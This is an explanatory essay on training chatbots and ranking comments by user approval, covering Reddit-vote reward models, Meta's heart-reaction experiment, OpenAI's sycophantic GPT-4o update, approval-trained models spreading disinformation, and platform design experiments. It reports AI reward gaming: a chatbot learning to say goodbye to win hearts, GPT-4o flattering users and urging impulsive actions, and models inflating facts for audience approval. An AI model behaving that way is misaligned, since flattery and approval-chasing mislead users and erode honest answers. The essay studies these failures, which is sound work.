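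Gao and colleagues also trained models to predict how many direct replies a comment would get and how long the conversation would continue after it. The comment "Can you tell me how it works?" scored 0.70 for conversation length but only 0.35 for upvotes. A chatbot trained to prolong conversations would probably ask more questions than one trained to collect upvotes.

The pairing rules don't make exposure equal. A reply posted 50 minutes before another can gather votes and move up the page before the second is posted. Requiring a large difference in score may even favour such pairs, since some of the largest differences arise when early votes attract more votes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that differences in visibility and social influence might remain.

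To get around this, they asked people to compare 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies, with five judges per pair. A weighted mix of the three predictions agreed with the judges 62.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding a model that recognised human-like writing raised agreement to 79.2%. Predicted reactions were useful but left out much of what the judges wanted.

### Forum votes as preliminary training

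The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit communities, handles timing differently. It includes a pair only if the later comment had the higher score, so an earlier posting time can't explain the difference.

This rule doesn't remove herding, according to the dataset's documentation, and the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one. The dataset also represents communities unevenly. AskHistorians, where moderators expect citations, supplied 3,541 pairs, while a forum for questions about science fiction supplied 32,945. A reward model using the whole dataset would be trained on about nine times as many judgements about science fiction as about history. Training on one community also doesn't prepare a model for an unrelated one. The documentation's example is using cooking preferences to predict preferences about cars.

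At Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used votes only for preliminary training. They prepared 1.1 million pairs from Reddit and 5.8 million from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. Each Stack Exchange answer with a non-negative vote total got a score of

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded, + 1 if the asker accepted the answer

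Answers with 7 and 10 upvotes both score 3, so they couldn't form a pair. Accepting an answer raises its score about as much as doubling its upvotes. Askell and colleagues also used 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages from before and after editors reversed suspected vandalism. The team then trained the models on much smaller sets of examples for particular tasks, such as judging summaries.

The preliminary training helped, particularly when larger models had only 500 or 5,000 task-specific pairs to learn from. But training on answers labelled only as good or bad worked better than training on the full ranking. Askell and colleagues suspect that models trained on the full ranking had to "unlearn" some of the forum's preferences.

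Researchers tested this idea by training models on an arbitrary order of 676 artificial symbols, after first training them on versions scrambled to different degrees. The more scrambled the first version was, the less efficiently the models learned the intended order, and a badly scrambled version was worse than no preliminary training. Forum votes are therefore most likely to help when the forum's preferences are already close to the ones a developer wants.

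### What current training uses

These datasets are now mainly of historical interest for chatbot training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that preference data works better when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because each model has its own patterns. Old Reddit comments can't provide such answers. Developers can instead ask people or other AI models to compare a chatbot's own answers, although the balance of human and AI judgements behind the latest models isn't public.

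Companies also combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written principles and liked by users. The influence of users' approval therefore depends on its weight among these rewards.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta used its own chatbot to test the effect of giving weight to user approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3), and tested each version of the chatbot on at least a million live prompts.

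| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. As a result, the chatbot trained on hearts learned to end conversations. The version that gave hearts the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, usually when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

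Only about 0.1% of replies got a heart, so a 28% increase means roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The same version produced about 2,080 more replies containing "bye" per 100,000. Most of the extra goodbyes clearly got no heart, but the reward model still favoured them.

Han and colleagues had good reasons to choose hearts. New users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot, and across ten earlier versions, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts. Although the model predicted hearts well, Han and colleagues found that it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and considered it useful mainly for tone.

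### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

In its longer account, OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed ChatGPT's memory and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The company says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift towards flattery.

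A small change in weights can make a flattering answer score higher than a frank one. Suppose the frank answer's score is 1 point higher on the main reward, and the flattering answer's is 3 points higher on user ratings. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.2 (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3). At 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The tests relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, much the same signals that had helped cause the problem, so they were unlikely to reveal that users were approving of bad answers. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the user results were positive. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to test for flattery and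 to let concerns about behaviour block a release.

### Training for a simulated audience

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so the effect of seeking approval can't be isolated from it. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports a more controlled experiment with two small open models, Qwen and Llama. Each model wrote pairs of social media posts about news articles. Twenty users with different personalities, all simulated with GPT-4o mini, chose the post they preferred, and El and Zou trained the model on the winning posts. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the users' comments. They ran similar contests for sales pitches and election messages.

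El and Zou report that disinformation in social media posts rose by 188.6% for Qwen under the second method, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or about three more posts in every 100. For example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died, even though it had been instructed to stay truthful.

Llama's disinformation on social media fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with the same training, even though its posts became more popular. Training for approval therefore doesn't always make a model less truthful. But Llama's drop was the only improvement across the two models and five kinds of harmful content. The other nine combinations got worse, including deceptive sales claims and encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

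The simulated users saw the posts but not the articles, so they had little basis for preferring the more accurate ones. Real voters are often in the same position, though some know the subject or follow the link. El and Zou tested only Llama's sales pitches on real people, who chose the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. We don't know whether real readers would have preferred Qwen's less accurate posts.

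### Separating popularity from quality

Votes can also rank the models themselves. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that started in 2023, visitors enter a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site estimates ratings with the same formula as the pairwise loss, except that each r is the rating of a whole model. Voters see both answers and no previous votes, which removes much of the exposure bias and herding found in comment threads. But they may still favor longer or attractively formatted answers.

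In 2024 the leaderboard introduced a correction that estimates the effect of style separately:

probability that A wins = σ(rating gap + style effect × difference in style)

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, a gap of 0.41 in log-odds. If A's longer answers would win 55% of votes between otherwise equal models, length accounts for 0.20 of that gap. The remaining 0.21 implies that A would win about 55% of votes if the answers were equally long. This correction may underrate A if its answers are longer because they contain more useful information. It also does not identify short, confident answers that are wrong.

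*HotComment* scores machine-written comments separately for quality and popularity. It uses about 1.4 million pairings of comments with articles or videos from three Chinese platforms. To assess quality, it measures how similar the comments are to popular human ones and has two language models rate their style, including creativity and emotional effect. To assess popularity, it uses a separate model for each platform to predict whether a comment would be a hit, and simulated users provide another estimate.

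A benchmark can rank models differently depending on whether it scores style or predicted popularity. GPT-4o's comments scored higher than a small Qwen model's for style (57.1 to 45.2) but lower for predicted popularity (71.4 to 75.8).

The popularity model correctly classified 82.6% of comments, but its task was easier than DialogRPT's. Popular comments were among the 15 most liked on an item and had either at least 2,000 likes or at least 10% of the top comment's total, while unpopular ones had no more than 10 likes. The comments also didn't have to be posted within an hour of each other, so some popular comments may have received more likes because they were posted earlier.

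*HotComment* also doesn't completely separate quality from popularity. A comment gets a higher quality score for resembling comments that were already popular, and one of the four style ratings rewards memes and other features that help a comment spread. An accurate but plainly worded correction could score poorly on both.

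## Changing the feedback readers see and give

A site that scores comments for quality can show readers that score next to the votes, so that they know when a popular comment has a low quality score. It can also hide the votes for a while, or give readers different buttons. None of these changes requires a new ranking formula.

### Showing a second score

Wu and Zhao tested the first idea on 496 Americans who had passed an attention check. Each participant saw four questions on topics such as immigration, military spending and government waste. Each question came with four real Reddit comments in random order. Two were popular comments that GPT-4o had scored low, and two were less popular comments that it had scored high. Participants chose the comment they would most want to post.

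Each participant answered one question with no scores, one with popularity scores, one with GPT-4o's scores (labelled "Expert Score") and one with both.

| Scores on display | Chose a comment with a high expert score | Average popularity of the choice | Average expert score of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Popularity only | 50.9% | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| Expert only | 83.5% | 4.3 | 6.3 |
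| Both | 68.5% | 5.1 | 5.7 |

When participants saw no scores, they picked a comment with a high expert score about two thirds of the time, compared with half the time if they had chosen at random. Showing them how popular the comments were removed almost all of that preference. The comments appeared in random order, so position can't explain the change.

Showing both scores offset the influence of popularity, but it did not clearly beat showing no scores. The difference was about 1 percentage point (p = 0.73), and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points worse to 7 points better. A site that already displays votes therefore has some reason to add a quality score, but hiding the votes worked about as well.

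The paper misprints the gain from adding the expert score to the popularity score as 0.326, or 32.6 percentage points. The correct gain is 17.6 points (68.5 minus 50.9). The 32.6-point figure is the gap between showing only the expert score and showing only the popularity score.

Wu and Zhao suggest that people who saw conflicting scores may have been confused or ignored both. A simpler possible explanation is that people gave the two scores equal weight and the effects cancelled out, since popularity alone lowered the share by 16.3 points and the expert score alone raised it by the same amount. We can't tell from the averages which happened. The short explanations that Wu and Zhao propose might help if people were confused. But if the effects cancelled out, a site would have to make one score more prominent, and so decide which it wanted readers to follow.

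The effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary thread, because the researchers used only comments on which the two scores disagreed. The experiment also can't show whether a second score discourages people from taking part, since every participant had to choose a comment.

### What the "expert" was

The positive-psychology rubric had a long, detailed prompt. To judge well-being, GPT-4o had to look for signs of life satisfaction, positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Good uses of social media included honest self-disclosure and civic participation. The list of 24 character strengths included humour and a liking for teasing, but the joke about there being only one government still scored 2.

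The prompt ended by instructing GPT-4o to combine its scores into a rating of "the comment's potential popularity", with 10 as the most popular. Taken literally, the number that participants saw as an expert's opinion was a forecast of popularity. GPT-4o seems to have relied mainly on the rest of the prompt, since it gave low scores to comments that had been very popular. It might still have given different scores if the prompt had asked it to rate quality.

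Wu and Zhao checked the comments by hand for clarity, relevance and a range of views, but they don't report comparing GPT-4o's scores with human ratings of quality. The closest evidence is the two-thirds preference among participants who saw no scores, which suggests that the rubric partly matches what people would like to say in public. They might still upvote quite different comments, such as jokes they wouldn't make themselves.

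Participants knew that the score came from an expert evaluation, but not who the expert was or how the scoring worked. They may have been responding to the word "expert" rather than to the comments themselves. Researchers could test this by attaching high expert scores to poor comments, much as Salganik and Watts reversed the music chart. If people followed those scores too, a site could use the label to steer them towards almost anything. Wu and Zhao acknowledge the risk of misuse and say the label's influence might change if users came to see the expert as biased.

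The paper's abstract also says that adding expert feedback "contributes to a less toxic community environment". The experiment didn't measure toxicity, and the participants never interacted, so they weren't a community. The claim depends on comments with higher expert scores being less toxic. That is plausible, because an insult should score badly for kindness, but Wu and Zhao didn't test it.

The choice was also hypothetical. *Outer Limits* (2026) points out that actions on a simulated platform have none of the reputational consequences of a real like, comment or share. A participant could choose an earnest comment without worrying that friends would make fun of it. Participants also didn't write anything, so the experiment doesn't show how authors would adapt to the scores.

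*Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (Neubrander, Reiter-Haas and colleagues, 2026) used a setting closer to a real discussion. Participants discussed energy and climate for 15 minutes on a platform where AI bots played the other users. Some saw social norms or interface features that encouraged curiosity. The results suggest that such designs can make people behave more prosocially without making the platform less pleasant to use, though 15 minutes is too short to show whether the change lasts.

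### Hiding scores for a while

Since 2013, Reddit has let community moderators hide each comment's score for up to a day after the comment appears. Readers can still vote, and the votes still determine the order. The setting therefore addresses herding but leaves exposure bias in place, and readers can sort the comments to see roughly which are ahead.

*How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit* (Tausczik and Cupani, 2020) looked at 226 communities about software and data science, 34 of which hid scores. It matched those 34 with 34 similar communities that showed scores, and compared about 395,000 posts over five and a half months. The last three rows of the table cover only posts that got at least one reply.

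| | Scores visible | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that got a reply | 71% | 80% |
| Replies with links, per post | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Blocks of code in replies, per post | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Poor replies, per post | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Tausczik and Cupani argue that visible scores discourage people from joining in, because a comment needs votes to get much attention, but that they also reward work such as writing code. If they are right, hiding scores increases participation but reduces effort, which would make it a poor choice for a forum where people mainly want working code.

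However, moderators chose whether to hide scores, so other differences between the communities could explain the results. The difference in the first row is especially hard to attribute to hiding scores, because a post with no replies has no comment scores to hide. Hiding scores could affect the first reply only indirectly, for example by making a community feel more welcoming.

The measure of poor replies counts comments that moderators deleted or that had a net score of zero or less, and both counts could differ between communities even if the comments didn't. Before matching, the communities that hid scores had about twice as many moderators on average (7.7 compared with 3.7), and those moderators may have deleted more comments. Readers may also vote differently when they can't see a score.

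The communities also hid scores for a median of only one hour. About half of all comments arrived more than an hour after the post, when the scores of the earliest comments were often visible. Reddit's data doesn't show when people voted, so we don't know how many votes came from readers who couldn't see a score. Hiding scores for a full day in randomly chosen communities would be a much better test.

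### What authors write after an editor's pick

Cheng and colleagues found that votes did little to improve commenters' later comments on the news sites they studied, but thought feedback from a trusted authority might do more. Wang and Diakopoulos, in *The Role of New York Times Picks in Comment Quality and Engagement*, examined 13.2 million comments that the newspaper published between 2007 and 2015, of which editors had picked 2.5%. They trained a model to estimate the probability that editors would pick a given comment, and used that probability as the comment's quality score.

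The median quality score rose from 0.353 for the comment before an author's first pick to 0.363 for the one after it. The improvement had disappeared by the sixth comment after the pick. Second and third picks were followed by smaller rises.

The typical pick scored 0.475 and the typical other comment 0.334, so the first rise covered only about 7% of the gap. A comment from just after a first pick would score higher than one from just before it about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement.

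The comparison group were people who had written comments with the same quality scores but never received a pick in the whole eight years. Their next comments got slightly worse, which makes the rise in quality among picked authors look more convincing. But this group excluded good writers whom the editors overlooked once and picked later, so it probably contained weaker writers.

The quality score also depended partly on how many recommendations and replies a comment received. If a pick made an author better known, readers might recommend that author's next comment more often, and its score would rise even if the writing was no better. On the other hand, the newspaper didn't email authors about their picks, so some may never have noticed them. That would make the average effect smaller than the effect on authors who did notice.

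Picks showed no sign of reducing participation. Authors who received one for their first or second comment returned sooner than similar authors who didn't. The main drawback is the staff time they require, and 81% of the articles had no picks.

Picks might also improve discussion by showing other readers what a good comment looks like. Replies to picks had slightly higher quality scores than replies to other comments, but the badge seemed to contribute little. In a statistical model that separated the badge from the quality of the comment being replied to, the badge was associated with a rise of 0.0016 in the reply's score. Replying to a comment of typical pick quality, instead of typical non-pick quality, was associated with a rise of about 0.007.

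*Supporting Online Discussions* cites this research as showing that highlighting good comments improves the quality of discussion, and bases its automatic highlighting on that claim. But Wang and Diakopoulos report only a correlation and recommend controlled experiments.

### A "respect" button

A different button label could change why people vote. "Like" is an awkward response to a thoughtful comment by a political opponent, so Stroud, Muddiman and Scacco tested "Recommend" and "Respect" as alternatives in *Like, Recommend, or Respect?*. The Center for Media Engagement published the details in 2013.

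The researchers had 780 people read one of two news stories. One was about a Republican lesbian, and the other was about a "right-to-work" law, which lets employees keep a job without paying union dues. Each story had four left-leaning and four right-leaning comments below it, each with a button beside it that said "Like", "Recommend" or "Respect".

People clicked "Respect" an average of 1.69 times on the four comments in favour of gay rights, compared with 1.13 for "Recommend" and 1.02 for "Like". Supporters of gay rights were also more willing to click "Respect" on comments that opposed their view. On comments in favour of the right-to-work law, the gap in clicks between the law's supporters and opponents was large with "Like" and smaller with "Respect". On comments against the law, the choice of word made no difference.

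The new button did not noticeably reduce participation. People spent about 130 seconds on the comments whichever button they saw, and in one case they clicked the new one more. Some of the extra clicking may have been due to novelty, which would wear off on a real site.

The results suggest that "Respect" weakens the link between votes and agreement, though people still clicked more often on comments they agreed with. The results don't show that "Respect" strengthens the link between votes and quality, because the researchers didn't compare the clicks with ratings of the comments' quality. People might respect a comment because it is well argued, or because its author is brave or polite.

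### Trust and distrust

In *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*, Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023) judged posts by whether they were true, which they could check. In their first experiment, 106 people saw 100 posts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, half true and half false. They could react to each with any combination of "like", "dislike", "trust" and "distrust".

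For the positive buttons, the researchers measured

discernment = share of true posts that got the reaction − share of false posts that got it

and reversed the subtraction for the negative ones. Discernment was 0.10 for "trust" and 0.06 for "like", and 0.16 for "distrust" and 0.03 for "dislike". People also used the trust and distrust buttons more often. Combining these results shows how often people pressed each button on true and false posts:

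| Button | True posts | False posts | Larger share ÷ smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 21.6% | 15.6% | 1.4 |
| Trust | 33.0% | 23.1% | 1.4 |
| Dislike | 22.0% | 25.4% | 1.2 |
| Distrust | 26.3% | 41.9% | 1.6 |

A single "trust" was therefore hardly better evidence that a post was true than a single "like". "Trust" had higher discernment mostly because people pressed it more often than "like". "Distrust" was a clearer improvement on "dislike", although people still distrusted about a quarter of the true posts.

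The second experiment tested whether these reactions would change what people shared. Another 288 people decided which of the same posts to share. Some then saw how many users had reacted to each post they shared. They believed the reactions were live, but the numbers came from the first experiment. Discernment in sharing was about 0.18 for people who saw trusts or distrusts, compared with 0.085 for those who saw likes or dislikes and 0.084 for those who saw no reactions.

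The researchers also fitted a model of how people make decisions. It indicated that people who saw trusts or distrusts gave more weight to evidence that favoured an accurate choice than people who saw likes or dislikes did, but didn't need more evidence before deciding.

In a third experiment, 391 people saw positive and negative reactions together, or none. Discernment was again highest with trusts and distrusts, at 0.10, compared with 0.04 for likes and dislikes and 0.01 for no reactions. Globig and colleagues conclude that the new buttons reduce the spread of misinformation without reducing engagement. But people who saw trusts and distrusts also shared more posts overall, and the averages imply that this included more false ones:

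| Reactions on display | True posts shared | False posts shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 25% |
| Likes and dislikes | 33% | 28% |
| Trusts and distrusts | 41% | 31% |

False posts fell from 49% of everything shared without reactions to 43% with trusts and distrusts, but their number would still have gone up because people shared more overall. In the second experiment, the new buttons didn't increase sharing, and people shared about 23% of false posts with trusts or distrusts, compared with about 30% with likes or dislikes. The effect on the amount of misinformation may therefore depend on how much the buttons encourage people to share.

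Three further experiments reproduced the main findings, so the effect on discernment is probably not due to chance. In three of the four sharing experiments, people who saw trusts or distrusts were also better afterwards at judging which posts were true.

### Separate votes for agreement and quality

LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, lets readers cast two votes on a comment, one for whether they want to see more like it and one for whether they agree with it. Only the first vote affects the comment's place on the page and the author's karma. The Effective Altruism Forum, which has many of the same members, uses the same system.

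Under this system, the gun owner whose polite objection scored −20 in a gun-control forum might get +12 for his contribution and −30 for agreement, and could conclude that he should keep his tone. Readers could also look for comments with this pattern to find strong arguments against their own views.

The second vote is most useful if people currently withhold upvotes because they have no other way to object. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* found that participants were likely to upvote 83.0% of viewpoints that fitted a Reddit community and 65.4% of those that didn't. A second vote might narrow that gap, but it would do less for readers who believe that a view they reject is also a worse contribution.

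There doesn't seem to be a controlled experiment on this design. On the Effective Altruism Forum, comments with high karma also tend to have high agreement scores. People may not really separate the two judgements, but widely read comments also get more votes of both kinds, so the scores would rise together even if people separated them perfectly. Suppose one comment has 1,000 readers and another has 100, and in each case 10% upvote it and 8% agree with it. The first gets 100 upvotes and 80 agreement votes, and the second gets 10 and 8. Accurate comments may also deserve high scores on both.

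A better test would remove the agreement vote from randomly chosen threads and ask independent raters to judge the comments. If having a separate agreement vote works, the remaining upvotes should match the raters' judgements less well in those threads than in threads that keep it.

The system gives readers two decisions to make about each comment instead of one. Some LessWrong members found this tiring or had trouble interpreting a pair of scores such as +8 and −9, and at least one felt less willing to comment as a result. A comment that makes three claims is also hard to agree or disagree with as a whole. Readers may also click "disagree" instead of writing a reply, in which case the commenter learns that people object but not why.

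### How people could game the new feedback

An author can test a draft against a language model's score as often as they like. With Wu and Zhao's rubric, they might add a sentence of gratitude or hope without changing the argument. Keeping the rubric secret would make this harder, but would also prevent people from challenging it. Automatic highlighting has the same weakness. Human editors are harder to test in bulk, though regular commenters can learn what the editors like.

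Groups can manipulate any feedback button. Friends can "respect" each other's comments as easily as they can like them, and partisans can "distrust" an accurate post that embarrasses their side. The reactions in Globig and colleagues' study came from people in a simulation, who probably had less reason to do this than partisans on a real platform. The third experiment also used only posts that Democrats and Republicans had trusted about equally, which left out the posts partisans would be most tempted to attack.

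Hiding scores stops a fake early upvote from influencing readers through the number they see, but the upvote can still move the comment up the page, where more people will see it.

On LessWrong, agreement votes are separate from karma votes and don't affect the order of comments, so a reader who wants to bury an opposing view has to use the karma vote. They can downvote a comment even if they think it is well argued, and long-standing members can cast votes that count for more. The upvotes that are the best evidence of quality probably come from readers who also click "disagree", but the ranking gives those upvotes no extra weight.

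## Changing what the ranking optimises

A site can also change what its ranking formula counts. It can add a model's quality score, look for approval from opposing groups, use survey answers, or stop ranking by reactions altogether.

Even an inaccurate second signal can help if its mistakes differ from the voters' mistakes. In the earlier model of 1,000 posts, popularity had a correlation of 0.5 with quality, and the rest of it came from provocation. Suppose a classifier's scores also have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, but its errors have nothing to do with provocation. The post that comes first then depends on the ranking:

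| Ranking by | Expected quality of top post | Expected provocation | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 1.62 | 2.81 | −1.19 |
| Classifier | 1.62 | 0 | 1.62 |
| Both, equally weighted | 2.05 | 1.77 | 0.27 |

Net value is again quality minus provocation, with both weighted equally. Combining the votes with the classifier finds the highest-quality post, because their errors partly cancel out. But using the votes also brings in some provocation, so the classifier does better alone once provocation is weighted more than about a quarter as heavily as quality. Two sites with identical data could therefore reasonably choose different formulas if they weight provocation differently.

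Ranking by the classifier's score also rewards the classifier's errors. The top-ranked post should score 2.81 on whatever wrongly raises its rating, just as the most popular post scores 2.81 on provocation. If length raises the rating even when it adds no substance, the top post will probably be very long.

### Constructiveness and curiosity in news comments

*Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, 2024) tested this kind of ranking on 460 American news readers. The researchers worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective. They trained classifiers to recognise constructive comments, curious comments and personal stories, then applied them to the comments on two *New York Times* articles, a political opinion piece (1,317 comments) and a restaurant guide (556).

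Each reader saw ten comments per article, either the ten that one of the classifiers scored highest or ten in the order the newspaper's site displayed them. The researchers removed vote counts and profile pictures. Readers then rated each comment section as a whole. These are the averages for the political article:

| Rating | Site's order | Curiosity | Constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative (1–4) | 2.13 | 2.65 | 2.69 |
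| Trustworthy (1–4) | 1.89 | 2.33 | 2.35 |
| Interesting (1–4) | 2.21 | 2.59 | 2.63 |
| Others would treat me with respect (1–4) | 1.75 | 2.07 | 2.04 |
| A newcomer would get hostile replies (1–5) | 4.53 | 4.16 | 4.14 |

The gains in informativeness and trustworthiness were about half a standard deviation, and the others were a little over a third. All were statistically significant except the effect of constructiveness on respect. But readers were no more likely to say they would look at the comments on a similar article, and some found the constructive comments exhausting because of their length.

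The best classifier depended on the article. Ranking by personal stories made no significant difference to the political discussion, where some readers saw such stories as emotional or biased. Under the restaurant guide, ranking by either personal stories or constructiveness raised the informativeness rating from 2.98 to about 3.3. Ranking by curiosity didn't help there, as people looking for somewhere to eat wanted answers more than questions. A newspaper would probably need different ranking formulas for different sections.

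The experiment doesn't show that classifiers beat votes, because none of the groups saw comments in order of upvotes. Saltz and colleagues describe the site's order as reverse-chronological, which was also the weak alternative in Facebook's comment experiment. Each condition also used only ten fixed comments per article, so one or two unusually good or bad comments could have produced much of any difference between conditions. Solving that problem would require more articles rather than more readers.

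The ratings also measured readers' impressions. A false comment written in a calm, well-organised style could make a comment section seem more trustworthy while leaving its readers worse informed.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

*Bridging-based ranking* keeps the votes but gives more credit to approval that crosses a divide. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, which began under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X then fits a model to all the ratings to decide which notes to publish:

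rating ≈ μ + user intercept + note intercept + user factor × note factor

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The constant μ is the general level of ratings, and the user intercept adjusts for people who rate everything generously or harshly. The user factor is a rater's position on the main line of disagreement, which in American politics is roughly left to right. The model estimates the factors from who has agreed with whom on past notes, without data on which party each rater supports.

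The note factor measures how strongly a note appeals to one end of that line. The note intercept is the helpfulness that remains after the model accounts for viewpoint, and it determines whether the note is published. In the published version of the model, a note needs an intercept of about 0.40.

Suppose μ is 0.4, every user intercept is 0, and raters have a factor of −1 if they lean left and +1 if they lean right. Two notes get these ratings:

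| | Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | Overall share | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100 of 100 | 0 of 10 | 91% | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Note B | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 90% | 0 | 0.5 |

For note A, the model predicts a rating of 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 from raters on the left and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 from raters on the right, which fits the ratings exactly. Note A has a higher share of helpful ratings than note B, but X would publish only note B.

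If nobody on the right had rated note A, the ratings alone couldn't show whether it was a good note or a partisan one. When the model is fitted to the data, it penalises large intercepts five times as heavily as large factors, so with the numbers above it would again produce a factor of −0.5 and an intercept of 0.1. In effect, the model treats one-sided praise as partisan until someone from the other side agrees.

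This takes time and leaves many notes unpublished. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, reported in 2025 that more than 90% of submitted notes had never been published. Published notes took an average of 14 days to appear that year, down from more than 100 days in 2022. Most articles in Stoddard's study had received over 90% of their votes within 12 hours, so a comment ranking with a 14-day delay would be nearly useless.

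A comment section could probably work faster, since ordinary readers vote in large numbers and a ranking doesn't have to wait for a comment to pass a threshold. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta has used approval from diverse groups as one signal for ranking comments. But the method needs voters on both sides, and a forum where nearly everyone leans the same way may have too few opponents to provide cross-group approval, even for its best comments.

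Cross-group approval also differs from merit. Both sides can share a mistake, and one side can reject a true statement because it is embarrassing. In a discussion of government waste, "we should all want our taxes spent well" might rank higher than a well-sourced account of waste under one president. Bridging corrects for group loyalty, but it doesn't check facts or reward arguments for being difficult and correct.

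### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest field test of alternative rankings compared five of them on Facebook, Reddit and X. Stray, Baker and colleagues recruited 9,386 American adults to use a browser extension between September 2024 and February 2025, a period that included a presidential election. The extension intercepted the posts each site was about to show and sent them to the researchers' server, which changed which posts appeared or their order within half a second.

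The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an unchanged feed or one of these rankings:

| Ranking | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions |
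| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that both parties' average supporters should find valuable |
| Add News | Inserted news on topics that matched the user's interests, from 95 credible outlets with varied politics |

"Bridging" means something different here from what it means in Community Notes. The first two rankings selected posts by writing style, while Diverse Approval used GPT-4o mini to predict how Republicans and Democrats would react. A post qualified if the model gave it at least 3 out of 5 for both groups. The team didn't systematically check these predictions against the reactions of real Republicans and Democrats.

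The main outcome was *affective polarization*, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. The researchers had planned in advance to combine all five rankings, which gave these results:

| Outcome | Change compared with unchanged feeds |
|---|---|
| Affective polarization index | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Gap in warmth between the parties (100-point scale) | −1.5 points |
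| Trust in people generally (100-point scale) | +1.7 points |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Index of experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence | No significant change |

The effect on polarization is very small for an individual. A random person with a changed feed would be less polarized than a random person without one about 50.8% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Stray, Baker and colleagues compare the 1.5-point change to the average rise in American polarization of 0.6 points a year, which makes the change equal to about two and a half years of that trend. Few users would notice an effect this small in themselves, but it could still matter if a platform changed everyone's feed.

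The polarization result is also less certain than the size of the experiment suggests. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. The result passed the usual 5% threshold, but it was one of ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. The estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, which supports the result, but they shared a control group, so they aren't five independent confirmations.

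"Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (−0.042) and "Add News" (−0.044) each had a significant effect on their own. The ranking that only moved constructive posts up did not, which may mean that moving toxic posts down matters more. But the data couldn't reliably distinguish that ranking from the version that also moved toxic posts down.

The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. That counts as less polarization, but not everyone would call it an improvement, because someone can score as less polarized while liking both parties less.

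Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, such as fewer meaningful connections or more content that affected them badly. Most of this decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts that participants hadn't chosen to follow, and news is often unpleasant. Add News was meant to improve people's knowledge of the news but didn't do so.

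The extra time on X is perhaps the most surprising result, because we would expect any change to an engagement-based ranking to reduce engagement. X's own ranking may not have been very good at keeping people on the site. If so, a platform could sometimes improve its ranking for both society and its advertisers. The exception was Diverse Approval, where people spent less time on X.

Average use across the three platforms fell by about 15 seconds a day. That is much less than the drop when platforms removed personalised ranking, though the extension worked only on desktop computers and changed only the first posts in each batch.

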